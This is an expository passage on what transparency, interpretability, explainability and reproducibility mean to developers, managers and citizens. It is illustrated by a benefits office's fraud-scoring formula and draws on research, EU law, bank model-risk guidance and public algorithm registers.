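Developers may have to change the system, so they tend to understand each of the four terms as a means of finding and repairing faults, whereas claimants ask about a decision so that they can accept or contest it. To a developer, transparency means access to the weights, the data and the training records. Interpretability means being able to find the mechanism behind a fault, explainability means having a signal about where to look, and reproducibility means that rerunning an experiment produces the same number.

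Machine learning researchers have not agreed on what these terms mean. *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI* (Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues, 2022) compared definitions from machine learning papers and found that some treat "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms while others separate them sharply. None of the papers considered how regulators, philosophers or sociologists use the words. Graziani and colleagues propose a technical definition in which a system is transparent if a person knows its parts and can simulate its behaviour. A developer who asks a colleague for the training records wants the files, which is a more basic request than transparency in this sense.

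### One fault for each term

Suppose claimants complain that the benefits formula flags too many honest people, and the analyst investigates.

The analyst starts with the code and the training records. In the training data, "address changes" covered the previous two years, but the live system counts every change since the person first claimed. Finding this mismatch required transparency about the data and the code, because the analyst could not have learned it from the weights alone.

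The office is also testing a neural network that reads whole files, and it gives high scores to people who have only sent back a form. In a small example of mechanistic interpretability, the analyst traces these scores to a group of neurons that respond to the word "returned", both when the post office returned a letter, which may mean a false address, and when the claimant returned a form. Switching the neurons off lowers the mistaken scores, which supports the diagnosis.

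The analyst calculates Shapley shares for the claims the formula flagged in January and notices that missing documents are the main factor far more often than usual. One of these claims scores 0.1 because it has two documents recorded as missing, one address change and an earlier overpayment. Compared with the average claim, the documents add 1.20 to its score, the overpayment 1.08 and the address change 0.30. The analyst opens the file and finds that the claimant sent both documents, which are still waiting in the post room. The field counts every document that staff have not yet registered, so documents delayed by the office count as missing. With the correct count of zero, the score would be −1.5. The explanation was faithful, because the formula did use the number 2, and it led the analyst to the right field. But the analyst had to check the file to find out that the number was wrong.

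Finally, the analyst repeats the original training with the same code, software and seed. The weight on missing documents comes out at 0.9 instead of 0.8, so the data must have changed. The database overwrites the count whenever the post room catches up, so the old claims no longer contain the counts the office had when it scored them. The failed reproduction has exposed a second fault in the same field, and the office needs to start saving dated copies of its data.

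### Explanations for engineers

Early evidence suggests that organisations used explanations mostly for this kind of checking. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed roughly 50 people from about 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools, and most of them struggled to find out why their models performed badly. The other 30 or so described how organisations used explanations. Feature attribution, usually with Shapley values, was the most common method, and engineers were the most common readers. Nobody reported deploying a global explanation.

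A company that analysed video of drivers had trained one detector for smiles and another for raised cheeks. Heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that influence the output, showed that the cheek detector was relying on the mouth, because people often raise their cheeks when they smile. The engineers could learn this from a few videos but found no useful way to combine heat maps from 100 million frames. An insurer wanted to show customers which past drivers had most influenced their premiums, but the calculation was too slow and picked out the same few unusual drivers for everyone.

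Organisations also withheld explanations from the public because the explanations often conflicted with the judgement of experts, and some could have exposed private training data. Most of the organisations that described their practice belonged to the Partnership on AI, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most companies.

These interviews are dated because they predate the widespread use of large language models. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of later research, finds that practitioners now use interpretability toolkits more and increasingly adapt SHAP and LIME to highlight what matters to their own stakeholders. That may have narrowed the gap that Bhatt and colleagues found, although a stakeholder can be a client or another department, not only a member of the public.

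### How well developers read the tools

An explanation helps with debugging only if the developer understands it. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, asked six data scientists what commonly goes wrong in their work, then built such problems into census data on income. One problem resembled the fault in the missing-documents field. For 10 per cent of the people earning more than $50,000, the researchers replaced the age with the average, 38, as a careless analyst might to fill gaps. The model's predictions then jumped at 38.

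Eleven data scientists examined a model trained on these data. Some used SHAP, and others used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input and lets the user see each one. Four of the 11 noticed the problem with age. Only one noticed that three job categories meant "federal employee". On average they found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the spike at 38 and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

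Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important input appeared to be the most important. They had less confidence in the model than the others but did not rate it significantly less ready for use. Only 5.6 per cent of participants could accurately describe what the scores meant in a chart explaining a single prediction. People with the additive model read their charts more accurately than people with SHAP. Participants with more machine learning experience were more reluctant to deploy the model.

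That study is also old, but a newer one found much the same problem. Weber (2025), in *Explainability for Embedding AI*, gave 21 people house-price data with planted faults. For example, Weber swapped the labels for longitude and the number of households, so that latitude appeared to matter a lot and longitude hardly at all. Two participants found a planted fault with SHAP and one with LIME, but participants were generally confident in the model. Fourteen of the 21 were computer science students, so professionals might do better.

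Weber suggests that experienced developers may use such tools mainly to confirm what they already suspect. An analyst who knew about the backlog in the post room would recognise it in January's Shapley shares. One who didn't might conclude that people forget their paperwork over the holidays, and leave the field as it is.

### Finding out where an agent went wrong

A coding agent, a language model that writes and tests software over many steps, might fail at step 30 because it misread an error message at step 4. A ranking of inputs would not reveal that connection, so developers rely on the agent's *trajectory*, the recorded sequence of its observations, reasoning steps and uses of tools. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares a trajectory to the execution trace that programmers use to debug ordinary software. According to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), the logs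 typically cover every model call, every use of a tool or stored memory, and every decision branch, along with error rates and delays.

These records provide transparency, but they can run to hundreds of lines. In *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, Joshi (2026) tested whether explanations make them easier to use. Joshi collected 32 failures from 87 runs of an agent based on GPT-4 and recruited 20 people, ten of them software developers. Each participant examined three failures, one with each kind of information. The developers' results are below.

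| Information provided | Found the root cause | Time to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Raw log | 42% | 8.4 minutes |
| Raw log and a chatbot's explanation | 68% | 5.2 minutes |
| Structured report with a diagram and suggested fixes | 89% | 3.0 minutes |

A clear report is plausibly more useful than a raw log, but the study's exact figures may be unreliable. Joshi designed the reports and ran the study alone. The paper's table of failures also lists one planning failure out of 32, while its discussion gives the share as 43.8 per cent. The software that sorted the failures by cause got 26 of the 32 right, so a developer could receive a well-organised report that names the wrong cause.

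Developers can check a suspected cause by intervening. *AgentStepper* (2026) describes a debugger that lets them interactively inspect, control and alter an agent's trajectory. A developer who blames the error message at step 4 could correct the agent's reading of it and see whether the later steps succeed. Adding the debugger to existing agents required editing only about 40 lines of code.

### Building on another company's model

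Most teams that build agents use a model that belongs to someone else. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams whose agents were in use or on trial. Seventeen used closed models, and 14 used off-the-shelf models without further training. If the benefits office did the same, its analyst would lose much of what made debugging possible.

| Term | What the analyst loses | What can partly replace it |
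|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Weights, training data and training records | The provider's documents and the office's own logs |
| Interpretability | Any view of the mechanism | Experiments on an open model, which may work differently |
| Explainability | Methods that need the model's internal activity | Altered prompts and any reasoning the provider shows |
| Reproducibility | Control over which model runs | Fixed versions and repeated tests |

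Interpretability is affected most when the analyst can only prompt the system, because prompting cannot locate the neurons responsible for a fault. Explainability is affected least, because the analyst can still submit altered claims and compare the results.

Reproducibility depends on the provider, which may change the model or the software around it without notice. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a cheap way to detect this. They send a model the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, together with the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. They repeat this in two periods, average the values for each token and calculate:

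S = (1/n) × Σ |a₁ − a₂|

n is the number of different tokens seen, and a₁ and a₂ are one token's averages in the first and second periods. If one token moves from −0.5 to −0.7 and the only other one from −1.2 to −0.8, S is (0.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.3. Some movement is normal because rounding varies with server load, so the researchers shuffle the measurements between the two periods many times and recompute S. If S is rarely as large after shuffling, the system has probably changed. In tests on small models, the method could detect a single step of extra training.

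They then monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses through which programs reach hosted models, every hour for more than four months. Using a stricter threshold, they found 37 suspected changes. None were at OpenAI, and 34 affected models with open weights. Most of the endpoints served open models, but these also had a higher rate of suspected changes. The figures for each provider work out at about 1.1 a year per endpoint for open models and 0.3 for closed ones. A developer who rents an open model therefore cannot assume that it will stay the same. The changes remain unconfirmed. xAI and Fireworks did not reply to questions about them, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details.

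### Fixed versions, tests and provider documents

Many providers offer fixed model versions that are supposed to stay the same. The absence of detected changes at OpenAI suggests that a provider can keep a version fixed, but the product built around it may still change. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces a decline in some users' results to three changes. The company had altered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a caching method that dropped earlier reasoning, and told the model to be less wordy. These changes affected Claude Code and two related products, but not developers who used the models directly through the API, the interface for other companies' programs.

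Providers also retire fixed versions. *When the Model Retires* (2026) studied open-source applications and found that four in five genuine migrations away from a retired model happened after it had stopped responding. The share was higher where the provider had given less notice. Even a planned migration can go wrong, because developers have fitted their prompts to the old model's behavior. Pan and colleagues found teams that kept old models running alongside new ones for this reason.

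Developers can protect themselves against model changes with behavioural tests, which send the same prompts at intervals and compare the answers. Ordinary monitoring measures whether a service responds and how fast. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* that an endpoint can pass those checks while the model behind it changes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) reduces the cost of testing by choosing prompts for which two answers are almost equally likely, since even a tiny change in the model can then alter which one it gives.

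When developers switch models, they need tests based on their own tasks. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the company Tursio runs a set of test tasks on the new version, rewrites the prompts that fail and repeats this until all of them pass. Tursio then checks the normal workload. Its first migration took a couple of months, and this procedure cut the time to a couple of weeks.

Few young companies seem to be equipped for this. *AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 AI companies connected with one startup accelerator. Three had structured test data with automated evaluation, and seven had no explicit criteria for judging their product. Pan and colleagues found in their interviews that 15 of 20 teams worked without a benchmark set and relied instead on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions.

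A behavioural test can show that something has changed, but not what. Suppose the benefits office resubmits the same 200 old claims every week, and the number of flags rises from 40 to 55. The analyst can stop using the model, but needs the provider to explain the rise. The provider may not know the cause yet either, in which case a developer with claims waiting has to decide what to do without it. For example, eight minutes after OpenAI opened an incident on 27 October 2026, its *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) listed three affected services and a "potential issue" under investigation.

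### When only the developer knows

An office that runs its own model can avoid most of these problems and still leave claimants uninformed. Suppose the analyst can inspect every weight, rerun every score and trace every flag, and has corrected the missing-documents field. The people the office wrongly flagged in January may have received only a letter saying that it had selected their claim for review, and the office can correct the field without writing to them again.

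Bhatt and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in lending. Risk analysts reviewed Shapley explanations before a credit model went into use, and the staff who made decisions could see them too. Borrowers did not see them, though the company that supplied the explanations hoped they eventually would.

Forwarding the developer's explanation to the claimant would not necessarily help. Sokol and Flach warn that an explanation meant for one audience may be incomprehensible to another. This one could also mislead, because a claimant who learned that missing documents contributed 1.20 to the score would probably send them again, even though the office already had them.

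## What managers mean by the four terms

The head of the benefits office has to answer for every flag, although the analyst built the formula and a caseworker opened the file. If the office rents its model from a supplier, its staff may be unable to inspect it. In *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, a guide for people who run public-sector projects, Leslie (2019) notes that it can be difficult to pinpoint who is accountable for an AI system because so many people share in designing, producing and using it. Organisations and regulators often settle this by naming someone, usually a manager.

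*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Meske, Bunde and colleagues, 2022) treats managers as a separate audience from developers, users, regulators and the people affected by decisions. According to the paper, managers need explanations to supervise how their organisation uses algorithms and to make sure it complies with the law and its own policies. While a developer repairs a fault, for example, a manager has to decide whether to keep using the system, and may have to defend that choice later.

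### The terms at a manager's desk

To a manager, transparency means having the documents needed to buy a system, approve its use and supervise it. For the head of the office, useful documents would include the supplier's test results for people like the office's claimants, a list of known limits, and the terms on which the supplier may change the model. The model's ten million weights would be of little use.

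Interpretability means knowing what a score means for the task and when to overrule it. The claimant's score of 0.6 corresponds to a probability of about 0.65 that a review would find something wrong, even if only a lost form. A manager could easily misread it as a 60 per cent chance of fraud. The head has to notice when the score's meaning changes, but doesn't have to follow the arithmetic. If caseworkers find faults in only 40 of the next 100 claims that score about 0.6, the formula is overestimating the risk, and staff should rely on it less until the analyst finds out why.

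To managers, explainability means being able to justify a decision to a board, a regulator or a complainant. The board may ask why the office uses a formula instead of checking claims at random, while the complainant asks why the office picked their claim. A manager who has prepared only for the board may tell the complainant that checks protect public money, which is a justification in Miller's sense rather than an explanation.

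Managers use reproducibility to mean being able to reconstruct a past decision from records. They rarely need the model to produce the same output again, but they do need to prove what it produced at the time and what staff then did. This is traceability, and an office with good records can still have it after the supplier withdraws the model.

Managers also ask who is responsible, a question that developers' definitions of the four terms leave out. In *Beyond the black box*, a study of financial institutions, Solaimani and Long (2025) combine transparency, interpretability and accountability under the name "explicability". They take the word from Floridi and colleagues, who use it to cover both how a system works and who is responsible for the way it works.

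### Instructions and logs under the EU's AI Act

Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions for use that state the system's purpose, tested accuracy, foreseeable risks and human oversight arrangements. Where applicable, the instructions also include information that helps deployers explain an output, and describe how to collect and read the logs that the system automatically keeps of its operation.

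Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to carry it out. The deployer must monitor the system and, if it appears to present a risk, suspend its use and alert the provider and the authorities. Any input data the deployer controls must be relevant and sufficiently representative. The deployer must keep any logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

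An office that bought its model would depend on the supplier for most of this information. An office that built its own formula would be both provider and deployer, so its head would in effect be responsible for the instructions to its own staff. Neither article would bind the office until December 2027.

The two articles leave several gaps. Article 13 does not entitle a deployer to the weights or the training data. The Act prescribes a minimum list of log entries for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, but not for benefits systems. A log of the software's activity may omit the caseworker's reason for acting on a flag. An office that deleted its logs after the minimum six months could not use them to answer a complaint made after a year.

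### Effective challenge in banks

American banks have had official guidance on managing models since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7) warned of losses from decisions based on incorrect or misused models. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators replaced it with SR 26-2 (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026).

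The new text keeps the older guidance's central idea, "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes this as critical analysis by people with relevant expertise, who assess a model's risks and bring about changes. They need enough independence to remain objective and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. At the benefits office, the analyst who built the formula is not independent enough to challenge it. A statistician from another department could ask why an old overpayment adds 1.2 to a score, but that would be effective challenge only if the statistician could also get the weight changed or the launch postponed.

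The new guidance gives managers much less specific detail about records than OCC (2011), the older text that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued to the national banks it regulates.

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it works, its limits and its key assumptions | "Adequate" |
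| List of models in use | Purpose, inputs, restrictions, people responsible and dates of checks | Enough information to understand the risks |
| Overrides by staff | The bank records them and analyses the reasons and results | Not mentioned |
| Suppliers' models | The bank requires evidence of development and testing, and plans for losing the supplier | The bank develops an understanding of the design, data and performance |

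The 2011 guidance treated frequent or consistently successful overrides as a sign that a model needed revision, and that advice is worth keeping. Suppose the formula flags 200 claims in a month and caseworkers set 70 aside as obviously sound. If later checks find faults in only four of those 70, the caseworkers know something that isn't in the formula. An office that doesn't record overrides would miss this sign.

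The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that the new guidance sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticize banks for departing from it. Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative AI and AI agents. It defines model risk in terms of adverse financial consequences, so it offers little to an applicant whom a model has wrongly refused, who has to rely on other laws for protection.

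In November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for generative AI and agents, which OCC (2026) calls "Super Intelligence", following an executive order. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists records that a bank may keep, such as a description written before deployment of what the system is and is not designed to do, which data it may access, and when a person must review its work. The framework also distinguishes a person who approves each output before use from one who monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene.

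The framework imposes no requirements on banks either. State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of American banks. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that their umbrella group has published similar material, including questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. Bank managers may therefore learn what counts as adequate documentation more from examiners' questions than from any rule.

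### Public registers as a management duty

Under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, the British government asks public bodies to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. In February 2024 it announced that central departments would have to use the standard. The official guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), gives as one example a tool that scores people to help determine their eligibility for benefits.

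Each record has a short description for the general public and a more detailed part for readers such as journalists and civil society groups. It gives the job title of a senior responsible owner, who should ideally be accountable for how staff use the tool as well as for its technical delivery. A lead official collects information from operational staff, data scientists and suppliers, then has the relevant teams clear the record. According to the guidance, most teams need three to five hours to write the record once they have the information. Teams may redact fields, for example where details would help fraudsters. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* now includes a policy on exemptions.

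For a manager, compiling the record may be as useful as publishing it. The head of the benefits office would have to find out what the supplier knows, and someone in a named post would become answerable for the tool. But no register entry covers an individual decision. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) mentions a published record for a tool that helps inspectors decide which vehicle-testing garages to visit. A garage owner could learn from the record that the tool exists, but would need the inspectorate's files to find out why the inspectors came.

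Compliance came slowly. When the register listed 59 systems, the Open Government Partnership, an international body, observed that a mandate alone does not bring immediate action. The government's progress log, *Working in the open*, reports over 70 systems in May 2025. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an account of the scheme from April 2026, reports 125.

Both sources report that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for all the relevant tools they had identified as of March 2025. This is progress, but the target covered only tools that the departments had found themselves, so a department could have met it despite overlooking a tool. The target also left out the many public bodies attached to the departments.

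An outside audit in Australia was more critical. Federal agencies there have had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025. ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) summarises an attempt by University of Sydney researchers to find and assess these statements. Very few had a clear, direct link. Some were detailed, while others did not meet the official standard. The researchers found no statement for 30 bodies that might have been covered, although the agency in charge of the policy considered those bodies exempt. They recommended, among other things, an explicit list of the bodies that the policy binds, since nobody can calculate a reliable compliance rate without one.

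### Defending one flag a year later

Suppose the claimant with the score of 0.6 complains a year after the flag that the caseworker held back a payment during the review. By then, the analyst has refitted the formula, and the head has raised the threshold from 0 to 0.7 because caseworkers could not keep up. The claimant has also sent in both missing documents, so the database now shows none missing.

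| Item on file | Entry for this claim | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The original formula, with its four parameters | The office reruns the claim on the new formula, gets −0.1 and cannot account for the flag |
| Inputs | Two missing documents, identified by name, two address changes and one earlier overpayment, as recorded that day | The office uses today's data and gets −1.0 from the original formula |
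| Threshold | 0 | A score of 0.6 appears too low for a flag |
| Reviewer's reason | Who reviewed the claim, when, what they checked and why they held the payment | The office can show why the formula selected the claim but not why the money stopped |

Even with the right inputs, two formulas and two thresholds make four combinations, and only one flags the claim. An office that kept the score but not the version and threshold would have to guess which combination it had used.

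The names of the missing documents matter more than their number. If the log correctly shows that the formula received a 2, anyone can reproduce the 0.6, but a claimant cannot dispute the 2 without knowing which documents it counts. If the file lists a tenancy agreement as missing and the claimant has a receipt for it dated before the flag, the head can see that the count was wrong. One purpose of the file is to help people find such errors by the office.

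Of all the entries, the reviewer's reason is the one software is least able to supply, and it was missing from the selection meetings in the recruitment case. At the benefits office, a note saying "flagged by system" would be little better than no note, because it suggests that the caseworker made no independent judgement. The head should also keep the document recording the formula's approval. If the approval covered only choosing claims to review, a caseworker who stopped a payment because of the score alone exceeded it.

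If the office used a hosted language model, it would have to save the full text it sent and the full reply, because it could not rely on a rerun to produce the same reply. A saved copy of any written reasoning in the reply would prove what the model wrote, but not what caused the flag.

These files hold addresses, debts and staff members' names. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) gives audit logs as an example of a measure that improves accountability but creates privacy risks. The office can reduce this conflict by limiting who may open the files and deleting them once the period for complaints and appeals ends. Deleting them after a fixed six months would protect privacy better but leave this claimant without an answer.

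### Whether documentation becomes box-ticking

Critics argue that such duties produce paperwork instead of understanding, because staff learn which phrases satisfy the form and managers then take a completed form as proof that the system is sound. Prégent and Grinbaum report this objection to ethics checklists, and a deeper one that no fixed set of questions can replace judgement, because what matters depends on the context. The Australian audit gives the first objection some support, since its researchers wanted the standard rewritten so that agencies could no longer comply "formally" without providing meaningful information.

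Prégent and Grinbaum reply that a checklist should only help people decide where to begin. In their training sessions, small groups discuss the questions, add their own and pick out the most serious problems. This is a good way to use a checklist, but the sessions last three hours and have a facilitator, and people may stop discussing the questions once they return to an office with a backlog.

The guidance for the British register also argues that filling in a record is worthwhile even if nobody outside reads it, because the team has to think through risks and responsibilities. That is plausible for a team's first record, but staff who have written many may start copying from earlier ones.

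Effective challenge is a stronger answer, since someone other than the form's author examines the system and can have it changed. A small office can apply the same idea with little effort. Every few months the head could pick ten closed claims at random and ask a caseworker who did not handle them to reconstruct each flag from the file alone. If the caseworker arrives at the recorded score in all ten cases but finds the reviewer's reason in only six, the head knows that staff are neglecting to record reasons. The 2011 bank guidance gave internal auditors a similar job, which included verifying records of how staff used and validated models. The box-ticking objection is convincing for documents that nobody uses, but much less so for records that a colleague regularly has to work from.

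### What researchers know about managers

There is less research on managers than on developers or users. Audits assess what organisations publish, and registers give the number of entries, but neither shows whether the responsible manager read the documents or changed a decision because of them. The British government's March 2026 evaluation of its register was about public understanding and trust.

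Interviews come closer to showing what managers mean. Solaimani and Long interviewed experts to test a framework for introducing explicability in stages, and concluded that financial firms should treat explicability as a whole, build it up gradually and apply it consistently. The experts' approval makes the framework credible, but does not show that managers who follow it catch more faults. Brännström and colleagues interviewed hiring managers for their recruitment study, but only in one municipality.

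Surveys often leave out managers or combine them with other groups, as Smith and colleagues' survey did. Prégent and Grinbaum plan training for engineers, ethics committee members, policymakers and students using a 2026 survey by Evans and Maris, in which respondents had particular difficulty turning ethical requirements into design measures. It is uncertain how far that finding applies to someone who buys a finished system.

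Researchers could test managers with a version of the planted-fault experiments by Kaur and colleagues and by Weber. They would give heads of offices a supplier's documents with something important missing, such as error rates for self-employed claimants, and record how many ask for the missing information before approving the purchase.

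## What citizens mean by the four terms

Chatbot users, people subject to decisions and members of the public have different needs. Someone who asks a chatbot about benefits can ignore the answer and ask elsewhere. A claimant did not build or approve the benefits formula, may first hear of it in a letter, and cannot take a flagged claim to another office. The public pays for the benefits office and has to be able to judge how it uses AI.

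| Term | Chatbot user | Person subject to a decision | Member of the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Knowing that an AI wrote the reply, and whose it is | Knowing that a model scored the claim, and who answers for it | Knowing which systems the government uses |
| Interpretability | Knowing how far to rely on the answer | Knowing what a flag means for the payment | Knowing in ordinary words what a system does |
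| Explainability | Sources and reasons to check | Reasons to accept or contest | The government's case for using the system |
| Reproducibility | The same advice for the same question | The same result for the same facts | Equal treatment across groups and offices |

For citizens, interpretability means being able to tell what a system's output means. The words "high risk" on a letter could refer to fraud, an honest mistake or a lost form, and a claimant who guesses fraud may be too frightened to reply. Explainability requires reasons that a person can contest, such as which document the office has recorded as missing.

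### Being told that AI is involved

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act covers the most basic kind of transparency. The table summarises the main duties it imposes, using the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* and the legal text in EdLaw's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*.

| Who has the duty | What they must do | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
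| Provider of a chatbot or similar system | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI | It is obvious to an attentive person |
| Provider of a system that generates content | Mark the output so that software can detect it | Help with standard editing |
| Deployer of a system that recognises emotions or sorts people by bodily features | Tell people that it is operating | Some lawful police uses |
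| Deployer that makes deepfakes | Label them so that people notice | A lighter duty for obvious art or satire |
| Deployer that publishes AI text on matters of public interest | Label the text | A person has reviewed it and someone has editorial responsibility |

These duties help the chatbot user most. They do not cover the benefits formula, so if the office added a chatbot to its website, claimants would learn that the chatbot was an AI but not that another system had scored their claims. The notices can also contain very little information. According to the European Commission, a deployer of emotion recognition has to reveal that the system is running but not what it is for.

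### A phone contract for €10 a month

Under Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disputed whether this was a right to an explanation, partly because the GDPR uses that word only in a recital. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, 27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that it is.

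A mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in the case as CK, relying on an automated credit assessment by another company, Dun & Bradstreet. CK therefore needed to know who had scored her as well as why. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the assessment. The company had already told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and it replied that a trade secret protected it from having to tell her more.

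In 2019 an Austrian court found this insufficient. The City of Vienna was responsible for enforcing the ruling but declined to, even though the company had provided nothing more, and CK went back to court. The Vienna judges noticed that the information sent to CK showed *very good* credit, while the assessment used against her had found that she could not be trusted with €10 a month, so the company seemed to have explained a different result.

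The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Dun & Bradstreet could not avoid this by citing the complexity of its calculations. It also could not just send her a complex formula or describe every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. If the Vienna court found two different results, the company would also have to explain the difference.

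The Court based this standard on the GDPR's right to contest automated decisions, which people cannot exercise effectively without understanding the reasons for a decision. The standard is close to the working definition of explainability, since it requires an answer that is both correct ("actually applied") and usable ("intelligible").

A company that fears revealing a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the person requesting access may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled out such a blanket exclusion. Having someone independent test the claim of secrecy is sensible, but it can be slow. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's press release on the case, notes that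 the national court still had to settle the dispute itself, more than five years after the first Austrian ruling.

### Whether the claimant could use these rights

The right to an explanation mainly covers decisions based *solely* on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. The benefits office might argue that the judgment does not apply to it because a caseworker reviews every flag. But in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a score can itself be such a decision if another organisation draws strongly on it. A claimant whose caseworker stopped a payment mainly because of the score would therefore have a good argument that the right applies.

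Article 15 also gives the claimant a simpler right, to see the personal data that an organisation holds about them, even if no automated decision is involved. A request would reveal that the office had recorded two documents as missing, which is where the post room's mistake lies. But organisations may refuse a request made only to obtain compensation, according to a ruling of 19 March 2026 reported in Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of ‘abusive’ request for access*.

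Under Article 86 of the AI Act, the right to an explanation also covers decisions that people make with AI. A person can ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The right applies if the decision is based on the output of a listed high-risk system, has legal or similarly significant effects and, in the person's view, harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The benefits office would have to explain the caseworker's reasons for stopping a payment as well as the formula's role.

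The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. According to an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, it may therefore have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR. That seems too pessimistic for public offices, where a person often approves the result and the GDPR's right is least certain.

The more immediate problem is that, until late 2027, an office could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain. The Austrian Social Ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which Article 86 would apply. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amendments of July 2026 did not postpone the article, but did postpone until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify listed systems as high-risk.

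The wait may be longer for systems already in use by that date. Under the transitional rules in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act covers an older high-risk system only once its design changes significantly, but public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If the benefits office keeps its formula, some claimants may have to wait until then.

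### A notice for the benefit claimant

The office could send a useful notice now, without waiting for the law to require one:

> A computer program run by this office selected your claim for a check, and a caseworker will now read your file. This does not mean that we suspect you of fraud. About 35 in every 100 claims with a result like yours have nothing wrong with them. The program used three facts from your file on 3 March, each of which made a check more likely: two missing documents (your tenancy agreement and your January bank statement), two changes of address, and one earlier overpayment, from June 2024. The program would not have selected your claim if one fewer document had been missing, or if there had been no earlier overpayment. If you have already sent a document, or if any of these facts is wrong, please tell your caseworker, whose name and number are below. We will correct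 the record and run the program again. You can also give your side in person and complain to the independent reviewer. We will not stop your payments unless a caseworker writes to you with a reason.

This differs from a letter that contains only the formula, and from a vague one that reads "Our system has selected your claim for review in line with our procedures."

| What the claimant can do | Formula alone | Vague letter | Notice |
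|---|---|---|---|
| Spot a wrong fact | No, because it gives no facts from the file | No | Yes |
| See what would have changed the result | Only by doing the sums with the right facts | No | Yes, for two changes |
| Check the office's arithmetic | Only with the right facts | No | No |
| Object to how much each fact counts | Yes | No | Only in general terms |
| Find out what to do next | No | No | Yes |

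The notice is best for contesting this flag, because a claimant who sent in the tenancy agreement would see the mistake at once. A claimant who wants to contest the rule itself would do better with the formula, which shows that an earlier overpayment outweighs two changes of address. The office should therefore publish the formula and link to it from the notice. The Court objected to sending a complex formula *instead* of an explanation, and many claimants or their advisers can do three multiplications.

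The notice also reveals that address changes count, which the office might prefer to keep secret to stop people from gaming the system. The office would need legal grounds to withhold this from people who have a right to an explanation. The GDPR lets states restrict that right, but only through legislation that is necessary and proportionate.

### The same answer for the same case

A citizen expects the same result even when irrelevant conditions change, such as the time of day or the branch that handles the claim.

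Suppose two neighbours have identical files that score 0.6. The office flags the first in May, when the threshold is 0, but not the second in June, after raising the threshold to 0.7. With good records, the office could reproduce both results exactly. The first neighbour may still feel unfairly treated, but the office can explain that it raised the threshold for everyone on a recorded date because it had too few caseworkers. It could give no such reason if the difference came from server load or from an arbitrary choice between two equally accurate formulas.

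Consistent results can also be unfair if the formula leaves out a difference that matters. The benefits formula adds 0.5 for a change of address whether the claimant moved for a bigger flat or to escape a violent partner. Rerunning it would never reveal this problem. The claimant who fled violence needs a caseworker who can take the reason for the move into account.

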